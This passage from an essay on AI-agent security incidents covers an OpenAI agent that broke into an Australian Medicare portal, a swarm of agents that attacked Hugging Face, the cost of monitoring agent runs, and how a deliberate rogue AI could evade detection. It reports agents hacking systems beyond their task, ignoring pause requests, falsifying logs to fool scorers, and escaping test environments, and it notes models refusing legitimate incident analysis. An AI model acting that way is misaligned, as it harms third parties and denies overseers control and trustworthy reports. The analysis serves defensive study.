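A less dramatic incident took much longer to discover. On June 18, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent couldn't get the data it was looking for from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

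Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice the entry. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on August 11, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its agents' past behavior. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10 by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws.

Documents that the Australian government released in November show that nobody read the warning email for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily check of that inbox (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Agency staff confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

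| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 700 | One |
| First entry | July 11 | June 18 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When the victim learned of it | Probably by July 13 | September 11 |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | July 20 | August 11 |

The agent read some non-public files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, deleted anything or set up lasting access, and the Australian government said the wider network seemed unaffected. Nobody stopped the agent, so its limited task and the kind of data on the portal must explain why it did so little harm. TechRadar reported that two state agencies and a national health institute may also have been affected.

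The contrast with Hugging Face is consistent with weak signals adding up, because one agent on one visit leaves far less evidence than hundreds of agents over several days. Two incidents can't establish a rule, and the victims also had different defenses. But a defense that relies on noticing many probes would give little protection against a patient attacker that makes only a few.

### What AI did for the defenders

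Hugging Face also used AI agents to work out what had happened, running them over its log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It says they did in hours what would usually take days. That comparison is based on its past experience, not on a second team doing the same analysis by hand, so how much time the agents saved is uncertain.

Hugging Face's first attempt failed because it used commercial models whose safety rules couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Forlini reports that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The episode supports the argument that defenders may have to obey rules that a rogue AI can ignore. It also shows that a defender can do some important jobs with a freely available model, even when the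 attacker has an advanced prototype.

The log was full of false leads. According to SANS, it contained the agents' running commentary and pieces of test code that looked exactly like hidden malicious programs. Nobody planned these as decoys, just as Iraq didn't plan for its Scuds to break up and confuse Patriot in 1991. Hugging Face stopped trying to sort real damage from false and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which no missile defense can do.

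The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists this kind of replacement and changing many credentials at once among the measures that worked. Both help even if the defender never finds out exactly what the attacker touched. They work only when the defender has clean copies and the attacker hasn't done something irreversible, such as publishing secrets.

SANS also recommends that defenders plant decoys of their own, such as fake credentials and fake servers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so any use is a strong sign of an attack. An agent that tries thousands of paths is likely to hit one. The idea is sound, but SANS presents it as a lesson from the incident and does not report that decoys stopped these agents. The post's author also helped write the study behind the recommendation, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm.

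### What does it cost to look?

The METR and Redwood investigation examined some 1,300 transcripts and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That puts the rough price of examining AI behavior closely at about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for experiments.

Nobody could examine every run this way. OpenAI's review of past behavior, which turned up the Medicare entry, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." At $300 each, examining a billion runs would cost $300 billion. Most runs are probably much shorter than the ones behind the $300 figure, but a company would still need a cheap first check to decide which to examine closely.

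The cost then depends on the first check's false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags one run in 10,000, a billion runs produce 100,000 false alarms. Examining those at $300 each would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. At a rate of one in 100, the cost would rise to $3 billion. Raising the threshold for flagging a run would save money but miss more real misconduct. A missile defender faces the same tradeoff when setting its sensors.

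Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the system that caught the attack. One success is good evidence that such a system can work, but it doesn't show how many harmless alerts the staff handled in the months before or how many other intrusions the system missed.

The attack wasn't necessarily cheap either. OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort," but without a price for that effort, we can't calculate the incident's cost-exchange ratio.

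### What staged cyber tests add

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well these models attack a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time.

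The simulated network also had no active defenders to watch for the intrusion, change passwords or disconnect machines. The results therefore measure how well a model can find its way through a network that doesn't respond. They provide little evidence about leakage through a defense like Hugging Face's, where linked alerts revealed the attack.

In another exercise, the Institute carried out 122 runs with live internet access. A human maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared software project, rejected the malicious code. This is close to terminal defense because the code had to pass through one well-defined point to do harm, and the maintainer could reject it without knowing who or what wrote it. The exercise doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code, especially if an AI sent thousands of plausible changes to thousands of projects.

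Staged tests can also measure repair. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the competing AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Current models are much stronger than those the teams used. But the gap between finding and repairing matters because an attacker only needs to find a flaw, while a defender also has to fix it without breaking the program and then get people to install the fix.

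### How would a more deliberate attacker differ?

Many of the ExploitGym agents were stuck on impossible tasks and kept looking for a way to pass. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents weren't trying to take power or permanently escape human control. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents give up on them, might have prevented much of the trouble, but neither change would stop an AI with dangerous goals of its own.

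The agents were also poorly coordinated. OpenAI describes groups that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A rogue AI with one consistent plan could avoid some of that confusion. It could also avoid acting on a weekend when hundreds of other agents were already drawing attention, and wait for a better time.

The agents sometimes tried to hide their behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. The agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation adds that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. They altered some logs within their reach, but the investigators saw no successful changes to the original records behind the transcripts. Keeping records where agents can't alter them is therefore a promising defense,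 though agents that were seriously trying to deceive people might have tried harder to reach them.

Some conditions also favored the attacker. OpenAI had turned safeguards off, and its staff missed warnings that they would now presumably take more seriously. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A similar attack might fare worse today, so the delays in July aren't a reliable guide to future delays.

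The known incidents are also only the ones somebody noticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies escaped from a test environment, made up results or did something their users hadn't wanted. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models involved. The true number must be at least 44, and nobody knows how much higher it is. OpenAI could find the Medicare entry months later because the agent had run on OpenAI's computers and left a record there. A rogue copy running on stolen or rented machines would leave its developer no such record.
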